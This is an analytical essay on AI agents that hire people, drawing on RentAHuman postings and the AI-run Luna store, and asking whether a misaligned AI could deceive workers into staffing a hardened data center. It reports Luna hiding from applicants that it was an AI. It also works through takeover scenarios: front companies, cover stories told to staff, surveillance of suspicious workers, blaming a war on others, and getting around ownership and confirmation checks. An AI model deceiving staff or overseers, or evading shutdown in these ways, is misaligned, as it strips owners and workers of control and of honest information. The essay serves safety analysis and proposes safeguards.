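In all the cases so far, people ran the hidden employer. Since early 2026, AI agents have been hiring people too. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal with little human supervision by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, sending emails and making payments. Agents can offer small jobs to strangers on RentAHuman, an online marketplace. An agent called Luna has recruited and managed the staff of a shop in San Francisco.

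### Small jobs on RentAHuman

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay humans to do things software can't. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. Agents can search these profiles, post jobs and pay through the site. Within two weeks the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 postings publicly visible on February 20. It identified where each posting came from using a code that the site's server had given the poster's account, with one kind of code for people using the website in a browser and another for programs. The website accounted for 204 postings. The other 99 came through programmatic channels, 52 through an ordinary programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

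Each posting also had a field for the type of poster, but it was almost useless for identifying AI agents. It read "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. A worker who relied on it would have thought that AI agents rarely used the site, even though it was built for them.

These workers, though, were not deceived in the way that staff at a hardened site would have to be. They often couldn't tell whether a particular poster was an AI, but anyone who signs up with a site called RentAHuman expects that an AI may hire them. Some postings made it obvious that an AI was hiring. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes one that begins "My human David needs someone to meet him" and asks for a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

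Use of a programmatic channel also doesn't prove that an AI was acting on its own, because a person can write a short script that posts jobs, or approve each job that an agent drafts. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account, which used the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor, posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Two others, under the name GroundAssist, posted tasks such as phoning a public library to check its opening hours and sending the answer to a web address where software would collect it. Some of the addresses were ones a computer uses only to reach itself, so a worker who followed the instructions could not have delivered the answer. A person wouldn't type out a job every 28 seconds, but may still have decided what the software should ask for. The count of 99 may also be too low, because the site can't distinguish a program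 that controls a browser from a person.

An account called Cursor Agent, apparently a programmer's AI assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant could hire people without the programmer noticing. If that happened here, it would be the closest case on the site to an AI recruiting for its own purposes, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was running the account.

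### Pay, coding and filled places

The postings offered a median of \$25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than \$10. The paper's abstract gives \$25 as the price of abusive tasks, but that figure is the median for nearly all the postings, including harmless ones. Median pay for the abusive types of task ranged from \$1 for following social media accounts to \$60 an hour for impersonating somebody at work.

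To identify the abusive jobs, two researchers read every posting separately and marked whether it raised a security concern. They then sorted the worrying ones into six classes, such as account fraud and identity impersonation. They discussed their disagreements, and counted a posting as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They report 24 disagreements on the first step and a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

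$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

These two figures can't both be right. With 24 disagreements in 303 postings, observed agreement ($p_o$) is about 0.92, and the highest kappa this allows is about 0.84. If each researcher marked about 51 postings as abusive, the number used in the paper's tests of some screening rules, kappa would be about 0.72, which is still reasonable agreement. But the six classes add up to only 35 postings, so the number of abusive jobs is also uncertain.

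The paper's figure for filled jobs is much further off. It says that 97.4 percent of the postings were filled or partly filled, which comes from dividing 295 by 303. But 295 is the number of filled places, and the postings offered 12,049 places because one job could ask for hundreds of workers. The correct calculation is

$$\frac{295}{12{,}049} \approx 2.4\%$$

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.8 percent, which doesn't match either. Nine postings, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295 filled places.

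Programs on RentAHuman could easily find willing people, since the median posting drew 29 applications, but there is much less evidence that the programs got work done. The records may miss some completed work. One researcher applied for a job that offered payment for following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, so other posters may have been getting free work in the same way.

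These data come from a single snapshot of a new site, and more than half the postings date from its launch week, when many people were probably trying it out. Two postings offered about a million dollars as a joke. But the two most relevant counts, the 99 programmatic postings and the 300 labeled "human," came from the site's records rather than the researchers' coding.

### When a small job is part of a crime

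Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be guilty if an AI agent divided a crime into small jobs and hired people to do them. His paper is a legal analysis of what agents could soon do, not a report of crimes he has observed. He calls the hired people "taskers" and compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. One tasker might rent a van and another might collect a parcel, without either suspecting anything.

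Under the innocent-agent principle in criminal law, a person who gets someone to carry out a crime unknowingly is guilty as if he had done it himself. If a poisoner gives a nurse poison labeled as medicine and she unknowingly kills a patient with it, the poisoner is guilty of murder and the nurse is not. Krook thinks the liability of a tasker working for an AI agent would likewise depend on what the tasker knew.

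An AI can't be convicted as the poisoner can, because the law does not regard it as a person or as capable of a guilty mind. If the taskers are innocent, there may be no one to convict. Krook considers three cases. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows their intentions. In the third, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime. The third user clearly intended the crime, so the main problem is tracing the order back through the agents. In the first case, which is closest to that of a misaligned AI, perhaps nobody intended the crime.

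He proposes strict liability, or conviction without proof of intent, for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge. This would be harsh on someone who earned \$10 by phoning a library, but it would give people a reason to ask who was hiring them, which would make unaware workers harder to find. English courts can already treat someone who deliberately avoids asking as if he knew the answer. That could apply to some of the saboteurs European governments accuse Russia of recruiting over Telegram, but it would matter less to a technician who repairs a cooling pump, because repairing a pump is not a crime.

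### How Luna hired its staff

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at \$7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, \$100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

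The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Luna set up its profiles on job sites and posted a job description in five minutes. About 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call with its camera off. The interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

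Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse people and put off good applicants. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. Vedomosti says many other applicants believed to the end that they were talking to a person, but does not explain how anyone established this.

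Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI because it expected that doing so would put off good ones, and a misaligned AI would have the same reason to stay silent. But Luna didn't lie to the applicant who raised the matter, and its silence could not have misled anyone for long. Andon Market advertises itself on its website as the city's first AI-owned boutique, and customers pick up a telephone to tell Luna what they are buying. The two employees report to Luna and must have known by their first day at work that it was an AI.

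They also knew who employed them. Their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added, "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

### How Luna managed them

Luna wrote a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. It then lost track of the handbook and repeatedly forgave an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

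On August 14, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired this employee and that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired anyone before. The logs show that the decision was less independent than this suggests. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, someone at Andon Labs suggested that Luna find and study the forgotten handbook, and Luna then recommended a formal warning. The person replied that several formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after being asked it. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

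Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven leading AI models. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company concluded that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, the company wrote that "most models would have done the same." If the replay included the leading question, it measured how readily a model agrees with a human's hint. A more informative test would be to leave a model alone with the attendance records for three months and see whether it noticed the problem.

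Luna might well not have noticed. In July an employee told it they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna was running on a newer model by then, Claude Fable 5, but it logged the delay as "no issue," according to News Anyway.

Luna also made scheduling and hiring mistakes. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. According to Moneywise, it once arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not due to work. It tried to hire a painter for the storefront and chose one in Afghanistan.

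Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

At Oak Ridge, visiting experts such as Segrè caught dangers that the workers could not see. At the café, the workers were able to correct the manager themselves because they knew what happens to an egg in an oven, and nobody had any reason to hide that from them. An agent that gives orders from a distance needs employees who understand the equipment and are willing to object, but such employees are also more likely to notice if their employer's story doesn't make sense.

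### What the humans at Andon Labs did

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks what it calls the Board when it gets stuck. Luna may order greeting cards and tinned fish without human input. But the logs described in Profile show that someone at Andon Labs regularly gave Luna instructions, and the formal conversations with the employee who was late seem to have taken place without Luna's knowledge. A separate monitoring system alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules.

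Andon Labs also supplied the money. The shop has made sales but no profit, and its bank balance fell from \$100,000 in March to \$61,186 five months later. At that rate, which includes the cost of opening, the remaining money would last about eight months. Luna's employees don't depend on this balance because the company guarantees their wages. An AI without such a backer would have to earn or steal enough to pay its workers every month.

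The company's human staff could also sign documents. In Stockholm, many of the firms that Mona dealt with asked for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that an AI cannot have. This did not stop Mona from doing business, but Vedomosti says that it added to the café's costs. Mona signed a three-year contract with the energy company Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest electricity, apparently because it could do so without BankID.

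The shop could hardly function when Luna was unavailable. Two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited in June and tried to buy mugs. The Next Web reports that Luna was offline and that the employee on duty could not accept cash, cards or an online payment because nobody had authorized it. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and it sent them payment links that failed and contradictory instructions. The mugs eventually arrived broken. This dependence on Luna did little harm in a gift shop, but it would be a much bigger problem at a facility whose cooling system had failed.

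### Working for an AI knowingly

People may be more willing to deal with an AI employer than Luna expected. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. However, the experiment tested only a single conversation, and the applicants who took the jobs did not go on to work for the AI.

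Felix Carson, who has worked for Luna, told a reporter that having an AI as his boss was disgusting but that he was there because he needed a job, according to Profile. He agreed that Luna was lenient and that a human would probably have fired his tardy colleague sooner. He hopes AI managers will not become common. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that people can dislike having an AI manager and still turn up for work.

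An AI employer might therefore not need to pretend to be human. If companies commonly used AI managers, it could admit to being one and lie only about whether a company controlled it. Its cover story would then be mostly true, and employees would already know that their boss was an AI.

A real company controlled Andon Market, and employees could complain to the people who ran it, so the store did not test whether an AI could deceive workers about whom they served. The employees sold candles and books, which takes much less training than maintaining high-voltage switchgear. On RentAHuman, workers often did not know who or what had hired them, but most jobs were small and needed little or no further contact with the employer. Neither case involved an AI agent keeping skilled workers for months while deceiving them in this way.

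## Whether a misaligned AI could staff a hardened site this way

Technicians at a site controlled by a misaligned AI would have nobody like the people at Andon Labs to complain to, or only managers as deceived as they were. No such site is known to exist. Most writing about the possibility is in essays and stories about AI takeover, which are more about whether the AI would win than about who would maintain its equipment.

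### What the takeover scenarios assume

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the most direct argument for a protected base. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that many AI systems with roughly human abilities have joined forces against humanity. People could respond by shutting down the servers, so the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters," where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. He suggests that they could persuade, trick or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them. The authorities might not notice anything wrong, because a human would officially own the property. AIs already running on a company's servers could instead use those as their headquarters while everything looked normal to the company.

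He thinks a fairly modest site would do, possibly underground. He estimates that training the first human-level AI takes about $10^{30}$ computing operations and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing work that went into training could therefore run a copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

or about 300 million copies for one year. On these figures, a site with 1 percent of the necessary computers would still have the equivalent of 3 million workers. But none of them could hold a wrench, and he says almost nothing about who would maintain the building.

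Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls his story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. In the story, a misaligned AI named U3 sets up several biotech companies with real staff, a real board and full legal standing. Lab workers in Moscow wear headsets that record what they see, and take their orders through earbuds. They believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but U3 is using their work to develop a weapon. When a ferret dies overnight with yellow fuzz on its muzzle, they assume an experiment has gone wrong, although it has produced the result U3 wanted.

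Clymer assumes the staffing is easy. He says setting up the companies is "stupidly easy," and by then AI managers are common enough that nobody finds the earbuds strange. U3 can also think far faster than any human expert and has plenty of money from trading and remote work.

The AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on people for longer. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the AI, called Sable, steals a copy of itself and gets access to 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. It earns money by posing as freelancers, using generated video in interviews, and has a human go-between put robots in a remote barn. It still needs people to maintain data centers, so it designs a plague that lets it choose whom to save.

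Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on these details. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, describes the story as one arbitrary route among many to the same end. Another page, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab." If that is right, the staffing problem mostly disappears. But the AI would still need somewhere to run while the assistants worked, and the biolab would need electricity too.

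Skeptics put much more weight on maintenance. The research group AI Impacts argues in a post that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power grid and make the replacement parts. It says GPUs last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could try to persuade or enslave everyone with the right skills, but they are scattered around the world, which makes this much harder than winning over a small chosen group. A reader objected that the post overlooks partial solutions an AI trying to survive would look for. Stockpiling spare parts is an obvious one.

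The closest discussion of staffing is *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in which Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves going without any people. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. She asks him about an easier version, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more earlier, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

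Lee and Cotra count everyone an AI civilization would need, including miners and the people who climb telephone poles. A single site needs far fewer people because it can buy pumps and chips on the open market. Sixty people might be enough to look after it, but only while millions of others who have never heard of it keep doing their jobs.

### A genuine site with a misaligned AI

Suppose a government or company builds a hardened data center, hires its staff openly and lets an AI issue the work orders. Later the AI stops serving the owners' aims, and the owners don't notice. The AI needs no new recruits or cover story. The technicians know what the site is and who employs them, and their only mistake is to think their orders still serve the owners' aims.

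Much of the takeover literature relies on workers who don't know their facility's true purpose, but doesn't treat this as a staffing method. The Cold Takes essay, for example, describes AIs that secretly use a company's server farm. For much of Clymer's story, U3 does most of its work inside its developer's data centers, protected by guards with machine guns whom the developer or the government presumably pays. In the book, a smaller version of Sable runs on every GPU in the world and designs the cures that doctors use to treat the plague. A technician who kept those servers running would believe, with good reason, that he was saving lives.

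People do this kind of work without being deceived. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that large numbers of people already spend their working days building server farms and power supplies for AI.

The work itself would also reveal little. Crypto AG's secret owners aroused suspicion because they wanted flawed machines, but a misaligned AI would want the cooling to work, as the site's owners would, so a technician would do the same maintenance for either. He could notice a difference only when the AI ordered something the owners would not have wanted, and even an order for a new steel door might not look odd at a site designed to withstand attack.

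The staff's loyalty to the owners makes this arrangement strong, but it is also the main weakness, because the AI can rely on the staff only while the owners are deceived. If the owners find out and can reach the site, they can tell the staff to cut the power, and the staff have no reason to refuse. The AI therefore has to fool the owners, a smaller group who are better informed and have the right to inspect everything. In Clymer's story, fewer than twenty people work in the developer's most secret division, and U3 controls the results of their experiments. The history of Oak Ridge can't show whether a real AI could deceive such people for long, because that is a question about computer security and AI research.

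### Employees of a front company

A front company would also have to deceive its staff about who employs them. The AI would need a source of money, a person or company that could legally own the site, and someone to sign contracts and meet inspectors. An owner who knowingly helped the AI could expose it, while an unaware owner would have to believe that the business he supposedly controlled was genuine.

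Clymer's biotech companies need to last only a few months, until the weapon is ready, and can buy standard laboratory equipment. A hardened site is more demanding. Building the hotel wing and bunker at the Greenbrier took three years, even though a friendly railway company helped the government. A front company could save time by buying an old bunker, but it would still need a large electricity supply, cooling equipment and builders.

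The staff could know that the site was a data center, but questions about the business would be harder to answer. A local manager would see the budget, deal with suppliers and wonder who the customers were. She would also be one of the people the site most needed to keep. She would be more likely to notice something wrong if she was good at her job, as the engineers at Crypto AG were.

A front company could probably run an ordinary rented facility for some months, especially if its workers were used to having managers they had never met. Running a hardened site for years would be much harder. Crypto AG hid its owners for decades, but it had the backing of two governments and executives who knew the truth.

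### Short-term contractors

Contractors are the easiest people to keep ignorant. An electrician who comes to replace a breaker seldom asks what the customer's computers are for. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman see a description of their task but not its purpose. They also tested seven rules for screening out abusive postings, which flagged 52 of 303 postings with only one mistake. But the rules looked for signs of abuses such as fraud and impersonation, which a request to replace a pump would not contain.

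In the same marketplace data, workers could do 91.7 percent of the posted tasks remotely, and only about 25 postings required someone to be there in person. Krook argues that an AI agent can use a hired person's senses as well as his hands, for example by asking whether some food smells bad. An AI could similarly ask a contractor whether a switch room smelled of burning. That would be useful for an occasional inspection, but a cooling system can fail at night, when the nearest contractor may be asleep many miles away.

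Every visit would also bring another stranger into a site meant to be hard to enter, and he would have to learn the equipment from scratch. Krook discusses the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Contractors would create a practical version of this problem. One might shut a valve for a good reason, and another might start a pump against it days later. Nobody but the AI would know about both jobs, and it would know about the valve only if the first contractor had reported it.

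Contractors could therefore help a permanent staff with specialized repairs, but they could hardly replace one.

### Which jobs need understanding

A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A staff of 60 would put about 14 people on duty at a time, before allowing for holidays and illness. The table shows which of their tasks someone can do by following instructions and which require judgment on the spot.

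| Job | From instructions | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Check passes, watch the gate | Decide whether to let in police or officials |
| Power | Read meters, test generators | Find out why a breaker keeps tripping |
| Cooling | Change filters, record temperatures | Trace a leak or blockage with several possible causes |
| Server repair | Replace a unit that software has identified | Find an intermittent fault |
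| Supply | Receive and count deliveries | Choose a substitute for a missing part |
| Catering | Cook, clean, order food | Very little |

None of the technical jobs requires a worker to know whom the site serves. But the tasks in the right-hand column need people who understand the equipment, and those people would also be the most likely to question orders that made no sense.

Server repair comes closest to the work of a calutron operator. Software can often identify the failed part, and a person can swap it without knowing why it failed. There would be plenty of this work. In Clymer's story, U3's hidden computers amount to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips spread around the world. If they were all in one place and lasted the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives, about 1,400 to 2,000 would need replacing each year, or four or five a day. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has listed replacing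 failed servers among the jobs that few if any robots could do. But the work is repetitive and indoors, so robots may well take it over before they can trace a leak behind a wall.

In power and cooling work, an AI could do part of what the supervisors did at Oak Ridge. A mechanic with a camera and an earpiece could get advice at any hour from a system that had read every manual, so he might need less training than a mechanic does now. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez says a guest made a similar suggestion, that unskilled workers coached by AI might do the work until there were enough robots.

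But manuals leave a lot out. In his debate with Cotra, Lee stresses the unwritten knowledge workers have about particular machines, such as which setting stops one from jamming. Cotra replies that AIs may learn such things from training or by trial and error. Trial and error with high-voltage switchgear could kill a worker, and a death would bring an ambulance, the police and probably a safety inspector to the site.

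Guards need very little technical knowledge, but of all the workers kept unaware of the site's purpose, they would be the least reliable. An unaware guard will keep out burglars and curious neighbors, but he has no reason to keep out police officers with a warrant, and he would want to know why if his employer told him to. If the authorities came to shut the AI down, an honest guard would let them in, even though this is when the AI would most need him to refuse.

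Catering staff learn more about a site than their job suggests. Even a cook who knows nothing about computers knows how many people are on site and hears what they complain about.

### Sixty jobs and 155 people

Over two years, many more than 60 people would work at the site. Suppose that staff left at 6.6 percent a month, the rate Wellerstein gives for plant operations at Oak Ridge. The site would need about four replacements a month, and the total number of people who passed through would be

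$$60 + 24 \times (60 \times 0.066) \approx 155$$

At Oak Ridge's ratio of resignations to dismissals, about 54 of the 95 workers who left would have resigned and the site would have fired the other 41. Fired workers are more likely to want to talk about their employer, and they no longer have wages to lose.

The replacements would also be a risk, because new employees ask basic questions that their colleagues have stopped asking, such as who the owner is and why nobody has met him. A newcomer who found the answers odd might lead the others to doubt them too.

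If each person independently has a probability $q$ of discovering the truth during those two years, the chance that at least one person does is $1-(1-q)^{155}$. That chance is about 79 percent if $q$ is 1 percent, and about 14 percent if $q$ is 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the value of $q$, and the calculation, like Grimes's leak model, assumes that workers are independent, which they are not if they talk to one another. It still shows that the AI would need to deceive each worker very reliably, because a 99 percent success rate with each worker would leave it likely to fail.

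The Oak Ridge turnover rate comes from a wartime boomtown, so it may be too high. If turnover were 1 percent a month, only about 74 people would work at the site over two years, and with $q$ at 1 percent the chance of discovery would be about 52 percent. Good pay and pleasant managers would therefore protect the secret as well as the equipment, by reducing turnover. But the calculation leaves out delivery drivers, contractors and families, who might also discover the site's purpose.

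A worker's discovery might lead to nothing, as Peter Frutiger's report to the Swiss police did. But Frutiger needed the authorities to act, whereas a technician in a power room may be able to act alone.

### What an AI would have that Groves did not

Groves's agents could listen to only a small part of what people said at Oak Ridge. An AI with cameras and microphones could monitor every worker for a whole shift. It could also remember exactly what it had told each one, even if all 155 had heard different cover stories.

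Giving each person a different explanation would be risky, though. Two mechanics could compare their accounts over lunch or at home, where the AI couldn't listen. The AI would probably do better to tell everyone the same simple story, which would make its perfect memory less useful.

Constant monitoring could also reveal that a worker was becoming suspicious before he had told anyone, but what the AI could do about it is less clear. Groves could have a doubtful man drafted or moved to a harmless posting. A private company could give him a better explanation or more money. It could also fire him, but that would leave a suspicious and annoyed former employee outside the site. Heavy surveillance might also drive away good technicians, who can usually find work elsewhere.

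The largest difference is in how many people would have to know the site's true purpose. At Oak Ridge's ratio of 1 to 3 percent, a staff of 60 would include one or two such people. An AI that directed the work itself might need none. It would then face no risk of betrayal by an informed insider like Klaus Fuchs, but it would also have no one like Kjell-Ove Widman to win over a doubtful engineer in person. No known principal has deceived a skilled workforce for long without such help.

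A front company would also lack Groves's official powers and the war aim that most of his workers shared. At a real government site, the AI would inherit much of both. The staff might already have signed secrecy agreements and be used to following orders without being told why, and they would believe they were serving their country. An inspector turned away by the guards would assume the government had good reasons, so secrecy rules meant to stop spies could also protect the AI from the government.

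### Before and after open conflict

A hardened site is built to survive an attack, but people have little reason to attack a data center they believe is harmless. While the AI remains undetected, an ordinary building would serve it nearly as well. The hardening becomes valuable once people know what the AI is doing and try to stop it, and by then the staff can know too.

Before an open conflict, workers whose wages and deliveries arrive as usual have no particular reason for suspicion. Once a conflict starts, they could learn the truth in several ways. They would hear the news on the way to work. Fuel and spare parts might stop arriving. Officials might order them to leave or to turn off the power. An AI could block phones and internet connections inside the site, but workers who go home every evening would still hear the news, and those who live on site would notice that they had been cut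 off.

Some workers might stay for a while, either because they don't believe the news or because they think a bunker is the safest place for their families. The Cold Takes essay describes an intermediate stage in which people can see that the AIs at a headquarters want independence and have done some unethical things, but not how dangerous they are. During that stage, staff could hear conflicting accounts for weeks. If the AI locked the doors, its workers would be coerced rather than unaware, and they would be within reach of the circuit breakers.

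The deception would work best if the staff blamed someone else for the conflict. In Clymer's story, U3 uses forged evidence and a faked order to start a war between the United States and China. Technicians at an American military data center would then see China as the enemy, and would have reason to stay at their posts and distrust strange instructions to shut down. They would be in much the same position as the workers at Oak Ridge, and the deception might last until someone they trusted reached them.

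Supplies would also limit how long a site could run. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need about 7 megawatts before cooling. If the grid connection failed, diesel generators that produced 4 kilowatt-hours per liter would burn about 42,000 liters a day, roughly the load of a large road tanker. Chips would run out more slowly. If they failed at an even rate over a life of five to seven years, 29 to 40 percent would be gone after two years without replacements. A smaller site, or one with its own power source and a good stock of spares, could last much longer. But it would then depend even more on the mechanics who maintained its generators, because nobody could send replacements for them.

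Neither of the two stories has ordinary employees who keep a bunker running after learning that its AI is at war with them. After the plague begins, Clymer's AI staffs its bases with people from criminal groups and cults whom it chose in advance and protected from infection. They know they serve the AI, which watches them constantly, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the conflict never becomes open, because people blame a human researcher for the plague and keep trusting the AI that treats them.

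### Checks that could reveal who is in charge

Public ownership records would help most against a front company. An AI is not a legal person, so some human or company would have to be listed as the owner, giving investigators someone to question. But an accurate record could still miss the AI. If an accomplice bought the site with money the AI had earned, he really would be the owner. At a genuine company site, the records would name the right company but wouldn't show whether the AI still served that company. Crypto AG's records led the Swiss police only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation.

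A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI would have a similar gap, because a worker could learn that his manager was an AI without learning whose aims it pursued. At a genuine site, he would already know about the AI. A misaligned AI might also ignore the duty. The rule would still help against a front company that pretended to have human managers, since an employee who discovered the pretense would have a clear violation to report, even without knowing the company's real purpose.

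Workers with a right to know about hazards could learn about a data center's chemicals, high voltages and fire-suppression gas, but these are much the same in every data center and would reveal little about what the site was for. Hazard information would be more revealing in a laboratory like those in Clymer's story, where someone might ask why an Alzheimer's project needed the strictest protection against airborne germs. At a data center, a safety inspector would probably matter more than the information, because the inspector would be another outsider who could ask to meet the management.

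Whistleblower channels work only if a worker notices something and somebody takes the report seriously. In the same story, a whistleblower at U3's developer gets a newspaper to report that the company has built "uncontrollable godlike AI," and some readers dismiss it as a conspiracy theory. A technician could report something much less dramatic, such as a manager nobody had met or an order to ignore a call from head office. He would need to reach people who could visit the site, through a channel the AI did not run.

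Staff also have power because the site needs them. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that people who can walk out have ultimate power over an institution, since it fails without them, and that automation would remove this restraint. As long as the deception works, it also removes the restraint, because workers who think everything is normal have no reason to leave.

At a genuine site, the best check is for staff to confirm unusual orders with a human they know. A telephone call would not be enough. U3 starts its war by calling a naval officer in a convincing human voice and giving him the correct authentication codes. A meeting in person would be much harder to fake, and it would be practical for rare decisions such as changing the locks, refusing an inspection or disabling a shutdown switch. However, nobody would think to confirm routine maintenance, which is most of what the AI would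 need. The check would also fail if the AI had deceived the manager who confirmed the order, so the manager would need a way to check the AI's claims without relying on the AI.
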